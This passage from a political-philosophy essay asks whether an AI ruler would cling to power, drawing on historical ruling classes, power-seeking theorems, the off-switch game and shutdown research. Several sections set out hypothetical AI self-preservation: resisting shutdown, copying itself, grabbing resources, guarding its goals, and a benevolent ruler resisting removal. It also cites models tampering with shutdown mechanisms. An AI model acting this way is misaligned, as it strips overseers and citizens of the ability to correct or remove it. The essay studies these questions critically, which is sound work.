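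The case for the Mamluks is also strong. They defeated the Mongols, ran a working system of courts and taxes, and kept power for more than two and a half centuries. Historians cited by Blaydes date the end of the stable period to 1341 or to about 1400, so the design worked for at least about a century. It is less clear whether it worked for Egyptians. Revenue from their land paid for a foreign army and its commanders' luxuries, and native Egyptians had no relatives or neighbours among the people in power. The isolation that kept mamluks from favouring local families also kept them from knowing local needs, which was half of Dewey's complaint about experts.

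### The Ottoman levy

The Ottoman sultans used slaves as administrators as well as soldiers. From the late fourteenth century their officers took boys from Christian families, mostly in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them for the sultan's service. This levy was called the *devşirme*. The most promising boys went to the palace, and some eventually became governors or grand viziers. Many others joined the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry. Istanbul Tarihi's *The Place of Soldiers in the Social Life of Istanbul* describes this system of *kul* (slaves of the sultan) as fundamental to the Ottoman state. The recruits' slavery was unusual in that they could own land and even slaves.

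The levy separated boys from their families, and a ban on marriage kept Janissaries from starting new ones. The ban weakened in the sixteenth century. Qalam's *Slavery, Equality, Fraternity* describes the corps as an all-male fraternity until early in that century, while TheCollector's *How the Janissaries Became the Most Powerful Force in Ottoman History* credits Selim II, who died in 1574, with allowing marriage. The corps had been designed to keep out soldiers' sons, but once Janissaries had sons, they pressed the government to give them priority as recruits, and the corps became a good place for them. The levy declined during the seventeenth century, although officials still took boys occasionally until about the first half of the eighteenth.

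The Janissaries also acquired collective interests. *The Economic and Social Roles of Janissaries* (Yılmaz 2011) studies seventeenth-century Istanbul, where Janissaries practised trades and lent money, and their regiments had their own endowments. Essays in *Halcyon Days XII* (2025) discuss Janissary businessmen on the Danube and the Black Sea. A regimental endowment differs from one a father sets up for his children. No single soldier owns it or can leave it to anyone, but everyone in the regiment has a reason to protect it.

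The Janissaries defended their position by force. Yıldız, in *Crisis and Rebellion in the Ottoman Empire*, lists nineteen uprisings in Istanbul between 1622 and 1826, and in six of them the sultan lost his throne. Urkmez, in *Irritable Istanbulites*, thinks military privilege alone cannot explain the Janissaries' aggression, and traces it to the psychology of the *devşirme* and a habit of rebelling against ill fortune. The revolt of 1807 began among auxiliary troops on the Bosporus, who had heard that Selim III meant to put them in the uniforms of his new army. Other soldiers and civilians joined them, and Selim lost his throne four days later. The new army threatened the Janissaries whether or not they had families, because it might replace them.

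Such conflicts began before Janissaries were allowed to marry, because soldiers without families still had an interest in their wages. In 1446, while the marriage ban was in force, Janissaries in Edirne revolted over debased coinage and won a rise in pay.

Mahmud II destroyed the Janissary corps in 1826, and his government had a strong motive to describe it as corrupt. Sunar (2009), in *When grocers, porters and other riff-raff become soldiers*, asks why most modern historians accepted this official view uncritically, and argues for looking at the Janissaries' social and political functions instead. Yılmaz finds solidarity between Janissaries and artisans, and shows Janissaries taking part in urban protests. On this reading, becoming fathers and shopkeepers gave the soldiers interests in common with ordinary townspeople, who had no vote and could benefit from armed allies. The old rules had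 removed private interests that the Janissaries would otherwise have shared with many of the sultan's subjects.

The old rules were never meant to benefit the subjects. Pipes, in *The Strategic Rationale for Military Slavery*, reports Max Weber's view that a ruler finds his most devoted troops in his own household. Blaydes and Chaney (2011), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, argue that Muslim rulers who relied on slave soldiers needed less from local notables, which gave the notables less bargaining power. European kings depended on powerful landowners to raise armies, so they had to make concessions to them. Selfless servants can therefore strengthen a ruler without making him treat his subjects any better.

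### Eunuchs and celibate priests

Castration prevented officials from passing their posts to sons more reliably than any law. Eunuchs held high office in Byzantium and under several Chinese dynasties, and the historian David Ayalon, whom Blaydes cites, writes that they were unavoidably a non-hereditary aristocracy. The anthropologist Ernest Gellner puts priests sworn to celibacy in the same category. In both cases the aim was to have officials who would not use their posts to found a dynasty.

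But a man with no children may still have brothers and nephews. John the Orphanotrophos, a eunuch who dominated the Byzantine government in the 1030s, helped his brother become emperor as Michael IV in 1034. He then arranged for their nephew to succeed as Michael V, who exiled him. Chinese eunuchs could adopt, and from 135 CE the Han court allowed them to pass noble titles to their adopted sons. The warlord Cao Cao's father was the adopted son of the eunuch Cao Teng. In 220, Cao Cao's son ended the Han dynasty and became emperor.

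These cases are famous exceptions and don't represent the many eunuchs who simply did their jobs. But they show that a rule can deny a man sons without removing his wish for a family. Eunuchs also had a reason to care about the succession even if they had no heirs. Their influence usually depended on being close to one emperor, so a new emperor with his own favourites could end it.

The Catholic Church is perhaps the best evidence that denying rulers family or property can work. Fukuyama argues that celibacy was vital to the Church's fight against corruption and helped it become a competent, rule-governed bureaucracy before European states did. Blaydes adds that priests who fathered or abused children damaged the Church's moral authority. But a rule can be worth having even if some people break it, and European monarchs had good reason to trust advisers who could not hope to found dynasties.

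### Officials who owned nothing

Communist states tried a version of Plato's ban on property for rulers. By law, society owned the factories and most of the land, and officials could not. Milovan Djilas, who had been one of the leaders of communist Yugoslavia before he broke with the party, argued in *The New Class* (1957) that the officials had become an owning class anyway.

Djilas starts from the Roman-law definition of property as the use, enjoyment and disposal of goods. Party officials set wages, distributed the national income and decided what to do with nationalised goods, so they had ownership in all but name. They had it only as members of the ruling bureaucracy. Djilas writes that "He who grabs power grabs privileges and indirectly grabs property", but that in this class "no one inherits anything except the aspiration" to climb higher. Unlike a capitalist, who keeps his factory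 when he leaves politics, a party secretary who lost his post could lose his house and car with it.

This goes further than the Ottoman and Mamluk cases, because here personal interest and the interest of office are almost impossible to separate. Officials got their comforts through their posts, so anyone who liked comfort had a reason to defend the party's power. Djilas cites a book published in Paris in 1951, according to which the average Soviet worker earned 1,800 rubles in 1935, while the secretary of a district party committee received 45,000 in pay and allowances. The highest officials also had country homes and exclusive rest houses.

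Djilas thinks this explains why the Soviet government forced peasants into collective farms. Production fell and millions of peasants went to labour camps, but the party no longer had to fear a large group of independent owners who could withhold food. He also thinks most members of the class did not know they belonged to one. They saw themselves as people with certain ideas and duties, and sincerely believed they were abolishing classes. If a citizen had asked them whether they were ruling for themselves, they would have honestly said no, and the citizen would have been misled.

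Djilas's theory explains too much, because it holds that every change communist leaders make serves the new class first. He counts even Yugoslavia's decision to abandon collective farming, made because peasants resisted it and output fell, as the class protecting itself. Perhaps it was, but a government that cared about the peasants might have made the same decision. His evidence about pay is more persuasive, although it mostly shows that officials liked being rich. They gave up legal title to property but kept the use of country homes. Plato seems to have foreseen this problem, since he limited his guardians to a soldier's rations as well as taking away their property.

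Many officials who controlled property without owning it eventually wanted to own it. Blaydes cites Steven Solnick's argument that the Soviet system broke down partly because middle-ranking officials seized the collective assets they were supposed to manage. Mamluk commanders had done much the same with land five centuries earlier.

### What would remain without the family

In the cases of the Mamluk endowments, the Janissaries' sons and the Byzantine eunuch's nephew, the officials already wanted to provide for their families. The rule blocked only one way of doing so, and they looked for another. An AI ruler would have no reason to do the same unless it had something like descendants to provide for, and if Yudkowsky is right, an engineered mind need never have such desires.

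The struggles over office are harder to dismiss. Baybars had rivals to fear, the Janissaries of 1807 faced a new army, and Djilas's officials treated criticism of how they managed property as a threat to their power. Other people in those positions would have had similar reasons to hold on to power. Still, those reasons depended on wanting something, if only to stay alive or keep drawing a salary. No ruler in history has wanted neither, so whether a ruler with quite different goals would also have reason to keep power is a question for theory.

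Such rules tended to fail when the people they bound could resist or control their enforcement. The sultan could keep Janissaries unmarried and their sons out of the corps while he was stronger than they were, but this became much harder once they could help depose him. In Egypt the mamluks were the government, so the men responsible for enforcing the rule against inheritance were fathers who wanted to break it. Plato's guardians would have been in the same position, with no one above them to object if they divided up the land. Restraints on an AI ruler would have the same weakness if the AI controlled the people or systems that enforced them. Even without children, it would have a motive to loosen the restraints if they interfered with one of its goals.

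## Theory: whether any goal gives a ruler reason to keep power

A ruler that cared about neither its life nor its income might still want to stay in office to finish its work. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that AI systems with harmless goals will still tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers act to prevent it. His example in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is turned off, so it will try to stop anyone from doing that. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It will guard its goals too, because a later version of itself with different goals might work against the present ones, as when an arsonist gives a machine that loves books the goal of burning them.

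In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro complains that very smart people still reject the argument that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, though his nine-year-old nephew can explain it to his friends. The argument is simple, but it depends on the robot caring about nothing except chess. A robot that also cared what its owner wanted would have a reason to let the owner turn it off.

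The standard statement of instrumental convergence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pairs it with the "orthogonality thesis", the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An agent can do more to achieve any goal that extends into the future if it survives. Resources help because matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose. Even an agent that only wanted to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as doing so had no downside.

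Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People have good instrumental reasons to fill out their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI ruler could likewise have an instrumental reason to stay in power without feeling any urge to. Bostrom also notes that a world government unsure of its own stability might hold back technologies that could help rebels, even if those technologies had good uses. The class-interest objection is about decisions like this one, in which citizens go without something useful to keep their government secure, even if no official gains personally.

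Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping its goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program can copy itself or move to another machine. An AI ruler might therefore accept its own deletion if its replacement had the same goals. Citizens who voted it out and got a copy would still be governed in the same way.

But Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would change its own goals. An agent might miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. It could solve this by adopting a final goal of keeping its commitments and letting others verify the change. An AI that needed citizens' consent to take office could likewise have a reason to turn itself into a ruler that leaves when asked, but this would work only if citizens could check its goals.

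### A benevolent ruler that expects to do better than its successor

Suppose an AI ruler cares only about the public good, and assigns a value of 1 to securing it and 0 to failing. The ruler thinks it has a 90% chance of securing the public good. Citizens want to replace it with a successor, which the ruler thinks has a 60% chance. Staying in power then has an expected value of 0.9 for the ruler and leaving has an expected value of 0.6, so it has a public-spirited reason to resist removal.

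But resistance can fail and do damage. If the ruler would win the struggle half the time, resisting gains only 0.15 on average, and the ruler should give in if the harm to public order and trust would be greater than that. It should also leave if it counts the citizens' ability to dismiss their rulers as part of the public good and values that ability at more than 0.3. Someone who agrees with Sparrow about domination would want the ruler to value that ability very highly.

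The ruler's doubt about its own judgment could also change the result. Suppose the 0.9 applies only if its judgment is sound, and that it will certainly fail otherwise. Staying is then worse than leaving once the ruler thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its judgment is faulty. That is a lot of doubt for a ruler chosen for its competence, but a confident ruler with faulty judgment can do much worse than ordinary failure. If that outcome is worth −3, leaving is better once the doubt exceeds one in thirteen, or about 8 percent.

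The citizens' wish to remove the ruler is evidence about its judgment. In the earlier case where failure is worth 0, a ruler might begin with a 10 percent doubt about its judgment. If citizens try to remove faulty rulers 80 percent of the time and sound ones 10 percent of the time, then by Bayes' theorem an attempt to remove it should raise its doubt to 47 percent, and it should give up power. If they try to remove sound rulers 40 percent of the time, its doubt should rise only to 18 percent, and it should keep power. Achen and Bartels argue that voters punish governments for shark attacks, and a ruler that accepted their argument might well assume the 40 percent figure.

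Yudkowsky thought that an AI would have no particular tendency to flatter itself, but random errors in its judgment can still make it resist replacement without good reason. Suppose the ruler is exactly as good as its successor, and its estimate of the difference between them is as likely to be too high as too low. If resisting has no downside, the ruler will resist about half the time, each time sincerely believing that it is the better of the two.

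### Counting the goals that favour staying

This benevolent ruler has one particular goal, but instrumental convergence is a claim about goals in general. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems that formalize a version of that claim. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, plays the role of a goal. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

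They define the power an agent has in a state as the value it could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

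Now suppose an AI ruler can either resign, which leads to a single permanent outcome, or stay, which lets it choose among three permanent outcomes. Each outcome's reward is an independent random draw, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Resigning gives the ruler a power of 1/2, because that is the average of one draw. Staying gives it 3/4, because that is the average of the highest of three draws. (With two outcomes to choose from, it would be 2/3.)

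For a ruler that cares about the long run, staying is optimal three times in four, because each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward and staying keeps three of them open. The ruler's power is calculated separately and equals the same number only by coincidence in this example. The odds would be the same if the four rewards were drawn independently from any continuous distribution. If staying kept 99 of 100 outcomes open, it would be optimal 99 times in 100.

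The theorems do not need independent draws. Any four different rewards, say 3, 2, 1 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six put the highest reward on resigning, and the other 18 favour staying. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements in this way when they say that something holds for "most" reward functions. They illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man, in which a move that gets the player killed leads to one "game over" screen, while the other moves keep thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

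Gaining power is not always worthwhile. A ruler that only wants to build a road, for instance, need not take control of the army first. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, but the second move is optimal two times in three because the more powerful position is a detour on the way to most of the outcomes an agent might want.

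Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the result from optimal agents to agents that make decisions in many other ways. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies it to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power for most reward functions, but only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. This is a serious qualification because, as Turner and colleagues say, trained systems are rarely optimal. They add that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI will seek power, and that they do not yet understand when such an agent would take power from others.

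### Goals that nobody drew at random

People who build AI systems do not choose reward functions at random, a criticism the philosopher David Thorstad develops at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but he does not think he could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Pointing out that he could also blackmail or murder her adds many rearrangements that favour crime, but it does not make him more likely to harm her. He argues that an AI with even a moderate capacity for moral learning would likewise not need luck to have decent values.

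Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how the model divides up the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal under most reward functions. By the same reasoning, designers could get an AI ruler to retire by giving it many harmless things to do in retirement. If a sensible AI would regard these as much the same, we can't predict much about what it will do by counting outcomes. I think this is the best objection to the three-in-four figure, which came from counting three outcomes for staying and only one for resigning.

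Thorstad also separates the claim that power would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he won't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

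This matters less for a ruler than for an AI that would have to seize power. Someone who would never try to become a billionaire might well protect his fortune if he already had one. Thorstad is also arguing against a very strong claim, that AI systems will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The class-interest objection needs a much weaker one. It applies even to a ruler that chooses a worse tax to avoid an annual vote, because that ruler has put keeping its office before the public's interest.

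As evidence that modern systems understand more than their literal instructions, Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of what it does. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites work in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

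Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and finds that much less follows than Bostrom thought. If two acts have different fixed consequences, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. So if staying in office and resigning each led to one fixed result, a ruler with random desires would be equally likely to prefer either. Gallow does find a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, which fits the case with three open outcomes, and a bias towards preserving one's desires, but none towards survival or resources as such.

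The remaining bias Gallow identifies is towards acts that leave less to chance. An agent with random desires may love or hate a guaranteed outcome, but a gamble averages over many outcomes, so it is less likely to be the best or worst option. This can count against seeking power. In a comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow says that plans that gain power are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he has no idea which bias would be stronger. For a ruler, the answer would depend partly on whether anyone knew what the successor would do.

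Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He treats a position as a set of available "lotteries" (probability distributions over outcomes). One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

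Staying in office looks like such a position, because a ruler that stays today can resign tomorrow, but one that resigns today may never get back in. But resigning tomorrow is not quite the same as resigning today, since a successor might need the extra day and citizens might value a ruler that leaves on time.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the ruler eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A power of initiative lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. A ruler that only wants to avoid one outcome will prefer the veto, while a ruler that only wants to bring about one outcome will prefer the initiative, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. So nobody can say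 which power is greater without knowing something about the ruler's goals.

These difficulties shrink as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer another position to absolute power, and most would prefer absolute power to nearly any other position. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than that of agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. An AI with supreme power like that of Plato's guardians is therefore more worrying than one with a veto, as in Brennan's model. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he allows that they might be averse to seeking power.

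The criticism about random goals does not remove the worry about a benevolent ruler, because its goal was not drawn at random. It resists removal because it wants the public good. Thorstad himself notes that seeking power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, is compatible with a selfless desire to benefit humanity. Designers who want a benevolent ruler to step down must give it some further reason to do so.

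### A ruler that is unsure what people want

Uncertainty can give an AI a reason to let a human switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a robot can prevent a human from switching it off, let the human decide, or switch itself off. The paper shows that if the robot is unsure what the human wants, and the human is somewhat rational, the robot has a positive incentive to let the human decide.

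Suppose an AI ruler is considering a policy that it thinks has a 70 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Imposing the policy is worth 4 units on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If citizens can always tell whether the policy is good, letting them decide is worth 7 on average, because they will stop the policy if it would do harm and allow it otherwise. The ruler therefore gives up control, since letting citizens decide serves its goal better than either alternative.

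Citizens make mistakes, however. If they misjudge the policy with probability e, whether it is good or bad, then letting them decide is worth 7 − 10e. This beats imposing the policy only if they are wrong less than 30 percent of the time. If the ruler becomes 99 percent sure of its policy, letting them decide is better only if they are wrong less than 1 percent of the time. In general, when a good policy would do as much good as a bad one would do harm, the ruler should defer only if the citizens are less likely to be wrong than it is.

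This is a problem for epistocracy. In this simple game, an AI that knew it was competent enough to meet Donahue's definition of an epistocratic ruler would have no reason to let citizens stop it.

An AI ruler can partly escape this problem because the robot in the original game is unsure what the human wants, and people usually know more about that than anyone else does. Dewey's shoemaker may be the better judge of leather, but he still has to ask the wearer where the shoe pinches. Similarly, an AI ruler could be almost certain about economics and still defer to citizens about what they want from the economy. But its uncertainty would shrink as it learned more about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the idea that a robot which knew exactly what the human wanted would need no off switch, since it would always do what the human wanted. That is reassuring only if the robot is right,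 because a robot that is confidently wrong about what people want has the same reason to ignore them.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs it might have and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It calls the original paper's more specific assumptions typically unrealistic. In both papers, one human controls the switch. A ruler would have millions of citizens who want different things, so somebody must decide whose request counts before the ruler can defer to it.

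### Making a ruler indifferent to removal

Designers could also try to build a ruler that does not mind losing office. Researchers call the general problem the shutdown problem, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares several versions of it. Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed it in 2015, wanted agents that would, among other things, repair a broken shutdown button. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses the button and do not try to prevent or cause this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replaces the button with a request, which the agent must obey only in specified circumstances. For an AI ruler, a constitution would have to specify those circumstances, because the ruler ought to obey a lawful vote but perhaps not a general staging a coup. The paper also drops the ban on causing a request, since an agent about to do something catastrophic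 might be right to ask people to stop it.

Utility indifference is a proposal to give an agent extra utility equal to what it would lose by shutting down. The benevolent ruler values staying at 0.9 and leaving at 0.6, so its designers would add a bonus of 0.3 for leaving at the citizens' request, and it would have no reason to resist. But the bonus has to be exactly right. If it were 0.35, the ruler would prefer removal and might govern badly to bring it about. If the ruler later expected a 0.95 chance of success in office, a bonus of 0.3 would be too small. So the designers would need a rule that adjusted the bonus as the ruler's expectations changed.

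Even a perfectly indifferent ruler would have no reason to keep the means of removing it working. It might abolish the electoral commission to save a little money, without any wish to stay in power. This is why Soares and colleagues asked for agents that repair their own safety measures. That is harder to achieve than indifference, because the ruler has to care about the procedure rather than just tolerate it.

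*ShutdownMod* lists several other approaches, including goals with a time limit. A ruler whose goal covered only a four-year term would have no reason to keep power afterwards. But it would also have no reason to care what state it left the country in, and it could still resist removal before the term ended.

The same list includes "POST" preferences (preferences only between same-length trajectories). An agent with these preferences favors one course of action over another only if both last equally long. As a ruler, it would prefer a good five-year government to a bad one, but would have no preference between governing for five years and governing for ten. It would therefore have no reason to give up anything to extend its time in office. However, a government may need to defend itself, and this ruler might not try hard to stop hackers from shutting it down. Its designers would also have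 to make sure that training had produced these preferences.

Omohundro doubts that this kind of restraint can last. If designers gave an AI a revulsion to changing its own code, he says, it would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve and perhaps build another agent to make the changes. This is a good objection to a prohibition when the AI's other goals still favour breaking it. It is weaker against real indifference, because an agent that gains nothing by staying in office has no reason to look for a way around the rule.

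### An interest of office without selfishness

An instrumental reason to keep power is an interest of office, because it comes from what the position allows its holder to do. If citizens replaced the benevolent AI with one that wanted to build as many cathedrals as possible, the new ruler would probably have a reason to stay too. But not every possible ruler would have this reason. A ruler may have no reason to stay if it has finished its task, has an equally good successor or sufficiently doubts its own judgment.

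Unlike a selfish ruler, the benevolent ruler would yield to a better successor, as would the council chair who wanted to end child poverty. If the successor's chance of securing the public good rose from 0.6 to 0.95, the benevolent ruler should hand over power at once and would not need a pension to do so.

However, a selfish ruler can be easier to remove. Citizens can offer a greedy dictator a comfortable exile, and he may take it. If an AI ruler wants only cathedrals, the only comparable offer they can make is to build many of them.

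A ruler's interest in keeping office need not conflict with the public's interest. If a benevolent ruler has the right goal and its estimates are accurate, citizens who remove it will be worse off, apart from whatever they gain by governing themselves. The two interests conflict when the goal or the estimates are wrong.

Citizens could try to find out whether their ruler is selfish or sincere by offering it a better successor. A selfish ruler would find fault with every candidate. But so would a sincere ruler with a mistaken idea of the public good, because candidates who understood the public good correctly would seem incompetent to it. The offer is therefore useful only if someone other than the ruler judges the candidates and can enforce the result.

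## Theory: whether shared interests make even selfish rulers govern better

Citizens who cannot remove a ruler may still live tolerably if the ruler profits when they do well. The economist Mancur Olson thought this explained how selfish rulers had kept order through most of history. If he was right, a ruler without personal interests lacks this reason to govern well, along with several reasons to govern badly.

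Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, traces the idea to his reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. A roving bandit takes all he can carry, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A "stationary bandit" expects to rob the same village every year, so he does better by taking only part of each harvest and leaving people a reason to plant the next one. He also keeps other thieves out. He will pay for public goods, such as courts and roads, if they add enough to the income he can tax.

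Olson calls this stake in the prosperity of the whole society an encompassing interest. Unlike the protection Malcolm attributes to elections, it works without votes, but only if the stake is large. Olson says a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to stop asking for favours only when they cost the country at least a hundred times what the lobby gains. A dictator who takes half of everything would stop much sooner, because he bears half of any loss.

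### What a selfish ruler spends on his subjects

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, modeled this idea mathematically. In a simple version, output is 100(1 − t), where t is the tax rate. People produce 100 units if nobody taxes them and less as the rate rises, because they keep less of what they make. The ruler's revenue is 100t(1 − t), which is 24 units at a rate of 40 percent, 25 at 50 percent and 24 at 60 percent. A selfish ruler therefore chooses 50 percent.

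At that rate he gets half of any increase in output, so a road that costs him one unit repays him only if it adds at least two. He will not build a road that adds one and a half, although the country would gain from it.

To compare this ruler with others, the example also needs a rule for how public goods affect output. It can assume that the 100 in the formula is what people can produce untaxed when the ruler spends 12.5 units on public goods, and that this figure is proportional to the square root of his spending, so quadrupling his spending would double it. With these numbers, the selfish ruler chooses to spend 12.5 units. Output is 50 units, of which he collects 25 and keeps 12.5 after paying for public goods. His subjects keep the other 25.

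### AI rulers in the same country

Suppose the ruler is an AI that fully values its subjects' income and has no other goal. If a constitution fixed the tax at 50 percent, the AI would keep spending until another unit of spending added only one unit of output. It would spend 50 units, output would double to 100, and subjects would keep 50.

It could do better still if it set the tax rate itself. It would choose 25 percent and spend all the revenue on public goods, leaving subjects about 84. But it would stop spending earlier, when another unit of public goods added two units of output. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, explains that a government that has to raise taxes to pay for something must also count the output that the higher taxes discourage. Here, one more unit of public goods takes one unit of output to fund and discourages another, so it is worth providing only if it adds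 at least two.

A different AI gives its subjects' income no weight and needs nothing they produce, so it has no reason to tax them or spend on them. In the example, output falls to zero. That prediction is too bleak, since people produce something even in anarchy. They could also form a new government if the AI stepped aside. The danger is that it might stay in office for some other purpose, or want their land.

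A third possibility is an AI that wants only to build cathedrals. It needs revenue, so it taxes and spends exactly as the selfish ruler does, except that it spends on cathedrals the surplus he would keep for himself.

| Ruler | Tax rate | Output | Public goods | Ruler's own purposes | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 50% | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| AI that wants only cathedrals | 50% | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
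| AI that values only its subjects' income | 25% | 112.5 | 28.1 | 0 | 84.4 |
| AI that needs nothing from its subjects | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three AIs has personal interests, yet one governs far better than the selfish person, one governs just as he does and one governs much worse. A ruler has an encompassing interest when it needs what its subjects produce, whether from greed or for another reason. Olson thought that autocrats harmed their subjects most through their desire for military power, prestige and territory, and an AI could want these things for the sake of some further goal. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, writes that a king with "no separate interests of his own" may be benevolent, but such a king may also be idle or obsessed with building cathedrals.

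A ruler with mixed goals can govern as well as a benevolent one. If the cathedral builder also values a unit of its subjects' income at one-third of a unit in its treasury, it gives up cathedrals and governs exactly as the benevolent AI does. At a tax rate of 25 percent, taking one more unit from subjects lowers their income by three, because they pay the unit in tax and also produce two units less. The ruler values that loss at one unit, which cancels its gain. The one-third threshold is particular to this example, but McGuire and Olson prove something similar about human groups. They show that a ruling majority stops redistributing money to itself if it has a "super-encompassing" interest, meaning that it earns a large enough share of the country's income.

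This result assumes that everyone pays the same tax rate. Under that assumption, it seems to support epistocracy, since a class of experts with a large enough share of the economy would have little reason to exploit everyone else. McGuire points out that rulers will behave differently if they can tax other people more heavily than themselves, or provide public goods mainly to their own part of the economy. The council of nine experts had this kind of choice, because a sales tax falls on different people from a tax on large incomes.

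Citizens could not easily tell from a ruler's budget whether the ruler was benevolent. McGuire shows that a selfish autocrat may provide more public capital than a benevolent ruler would, because the autocrat's heavy taxes can shrink the economy so much that he invests more to make up for some of the loss. So an AI that built many roads and schools might care about its subjects, or it might be trying to restore its tax base.

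A benevolent AI might also be unable to do much good in a subordinate post. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, consider a province with a benevolent government inside a country ruled by a selfish autocrat, who has already set taxes to suit himself. With the numbers above, each further unit of provincial tax would lower output by two units, and spending it on public goods would raise output by two. People would produce as much as before but be one unit poorer, so the benevolent government does best by doing nothing. This assumes that it can only add to the autocrat's taxes. An AI that could persuade him to lower them would be more useful.

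### Rulers who expect to leave or fear removal

A selfish ruler protects his subjects' property only if he expects to be around to tax it. Suppose a mill is worth 100 units and pays 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last twenty years gains more by taxing the mill, but one who expects to last a year gains more by seizing it. Olson thinks this is why subjects had good reason to say "long live the king", and why hereditary monarchy could be useful even though a king's son was rarely the best person for the job.

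An AI does not age, so it could plan further ahead than any king. But its citizens might plan to replace it with a better model in two years. That plan would not change how the benevolent AI governed, because it would still care what happened to people afterwards. But the cathedral builder would have reason to seize the mills and build what it could in the time left, unless it expected its successor to want cathedrals too. Making an AI ruler easy to dismiss is a sensible precaution, but it can make a ruler with the wrong goals behave worse while in office. Democracies have a version of this problem, since elected leaders serve short terms. Olson's answer is that independent courts protect property and contracts whoever is in office.

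Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and doubts that this describes Stalin or Mao. In Djilas's account of Soviet collective farming, for example, the party gave up output to make itself safer. McGuire's model cannot account for this, because he assumes that the king keeps power without spending anything on it. A ruler who fears removal may prefer poor subjects who cannot resist him to rich ones who can, so the more he wants to keep office, the weaker his encompassing interest in their prosperity.

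### Money that does not come from subjects

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government lives largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, and depends little on taxing its people. Many of them think this makes such governments less responsive to citizens. The McGuire–Olson model alone does not explain why. If the selfish ruler also received 100 units a year from an oilfield, he would still spend 12.5 on public goods, since that spending would still pay for itself. The explanation needs a further assumption, for example that oil money buys the army's loyalty, or that people who pay little tax take less interest in what the government does.

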